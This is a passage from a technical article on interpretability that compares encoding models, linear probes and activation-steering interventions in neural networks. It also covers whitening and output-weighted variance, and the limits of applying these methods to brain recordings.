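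Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested which direction has the larger effect on behavior. They varied the direction gradually with the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. A small λ gives less weight to directions that vary for other reasons, which makes a better probe. A large λ gives almost exactly Δμ. The researchers compared the directions at equal side effects, meaning that each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

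In tests of truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, the best direction for changing behavior was closer to Δμ than the best probe was in all six combinations of model and feature. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21–64% of Δμ's effect. For sentiment, it worked about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two had 27–56% more effect. This gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and for changing behavior were matched. The encoding direction, Δμ, is a sensible first choice for an intervention, but not always the best one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise found that results on one image dataset improved steadily as the direction moved from the probe toward the mean difference.

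Some interventions have precise effects. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a transformer chooses a taxi's route through a street network. The researchers subtracted the feature for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection, where reaching the goal required a different move. The transformer chose the move that suited the new location in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0% when they used random intersections and 0% without an edit. The 93.0% may be slightly high because they compared edit strengths on the same scenes.

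Other interventions show that a readable value can have no effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested three versions of a language model on a task that requires updating a hidden state step by step. A probe could read one part of the state perfectly in every version, as expected, since the text contained that value. When the researchers edited the value in the activations, the version trained on all the intermediate steps gave the next state that followed from the edited value 80% of the time in one form of the task and 91% in another. The original model and a version trained only on final answers stayed at chance.

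A successful intervention shows that a feature matters, but other features may matter too. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use regression or principal components to choose what to change, so they may never test a feature that accounts for little variance. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, making one mechanism look like the only one. Large changes can produce activations that no real input would produce, and we may learn little about how the network normally works from its response to them.

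### Rescaling and weighting the activations

Another response is to change how we measure variance. Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has a variance of 1. In our three-feature layer, a, b and c would then each explain a third of the variance, and b would no longer look negligible.

In one experiment in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), the variances of a network's components ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. The paper also shows that rescaling a layer can change which inputs look similar without changing the network's function. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whitening activations before training SAEs eliminated "dead" features,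 which never become active. According to that paper, however, directions with more variance may contain more of the structure worth finding, and whitening removes their advantage.

Whitening also makes encoding scores rank features in the same order as linear probes do, because the share of a layer's variance that one feature explains becomes exactly the R² of the best linear probe for that feature, divided by the number of directions. It also gives c as much weight as a and b, even though the output does not depend on c. This can be a serious problem. The easy-and-hard network had only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last layer had to be irrelevant to behavior.

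We can avoid that problem by weighting each direction by its effect on the output. *FishBack* (2026) derives a formula for the effect of a small change in activations, δ:

change in the prediction ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

J contains the derivatives of the network's final representation with respect to the activations. H describes how much the network's predicted probabilities change when that representation changes. Weighting an encoding model's errors by G would penalize errors that affect those probabilities much more than errors that don't.

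For our invented layer, we can use a simpler version, the squared change in the output. Suppose the later layers compute the product smoothly. A small step along u then changes the output by b/3 times the step's length, a small step along v changes it by 2a times the length, and a step along w has no effect.

| Feature | Variance | Squared slope | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 1/9 | 1 |
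| b | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| c | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Features a and b now count equally and c doesn't count at all, which matches their roles. Real networks are harder to handle because the slopes differ from input to input and describe only the effects of small changes. Also, when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, H is close to zero, so even a feature that determined the answer may get little weight. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses the same idea to explain how two similar activation vectors can lead to very different predictions, but it doesn't compute the weights in its experiments. For encoding models, the approach is still more a proposal than an established method.

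### Pairing encoding with decoding

The simplest of these remedies is to fit a probe alongside the encoding model. For one feature and one unit, linear prediction works equally well in both directions, because both scores are the same squared correlation. If a feature explains 30% of a unit's variance, it can be decoded from that unit with an R² of 0.3. A feature with a high encoding score can therefore be at least partly decoded, but one with a low score may still be decodable from many units together, as in the earlier example of questions in a layer of 1,000 units.

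Shen and colleagues also tested a version of wav2vec2 trained further to recognize words. A probe of its top layers could still identify speakers better than a simple baseline, but speaker identity contributed very little to the encoding model.

In our example, pairing the two models would reveal b, which a probe decodes perfectly despite its low encoding score. But we couldn't distinguish b from an equally faint feature that doesn't affect the output. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and can't establish what role a feature plays in the network's computation.

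### Why brains allow much less

In brain studies, researchers can pair encoding with decoding using only the recordings, but the other remedies are much harder to apply.

To intervene along a fitted direction, researchers would have to raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others by chosen amounts. No current method can do this across a region of the human brain. Prince and colleagues list alternatives, including studying the effects of brain damage, magnetic or electrical stimulation, drugs that silence an area, and optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. They call these methods powerful but costly and difficult. One study they cite found that magnetic stimulation of a body-selective area impaired people's visual processing of body parts. This is good evidence that people use the area to see bodies, but the stimulation disturbs many neurons at once, so it can't show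 which of the area's features matter.

Changing the stimulus, as in the tests with new stories described earlier, is easier and can confirm that a feature changes a voxel's activity. But a new story affects the whole brain, so if the person's behavior also changes, we can't tell whether that voxel was responsible.

Noise makes whitening less useful. Suppose we measured our two-feature layer with noise of variance 1 in each direction. Then a explains 9 of the 10 units of variance along u (90%), and b explains 0.25 of the 1.25 units along v (20%). Whitening gives both directions the same total variance, but it doesn't change these percentages because it scales the noise along with the signal. The film experiment also had far more voxels than scans, so most directions have no measured variance, and we can't whiten them without further assumptions.

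Weighting by the effect on behavior would require knowing how much a small change in each voxel's activity would change what the person does next. Software can compute the equivalent for units in an artificial neural network, but nobody has a description of a human brain that would allow the same calculation.

### What prediction establishes without an intervention

If a feature predicts activity on new inputs, the activity contains information about that feature or about something that correlates with it. When researchers choose the stimuli and vary the feature independently of others, they can also conclude that the feature affects the activity. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives separate rules for experiments that relate brain activity to a stimulus and those that relate it to a person's response. It also shows that researchers can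 find further causal claims to test by experiment if they fit both encoding and decoding models to the same data.

A feature's share of the variance can also affect what another system learns from the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their easy-and-hard networks, with labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. An encoding model can therefore help predict which features such a system will pick up.

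A high score also makes a feature a good candidate for an intervention, and the fitted weights suggest which direction to change and by how much. In the easy-and-hard network, the feature that dominated the variance controlled its own output. But a low score is weak evidence that a system ignores a feature. In the two-feature layer, b explained only 3% of the variance and still determined the output as much as a did.
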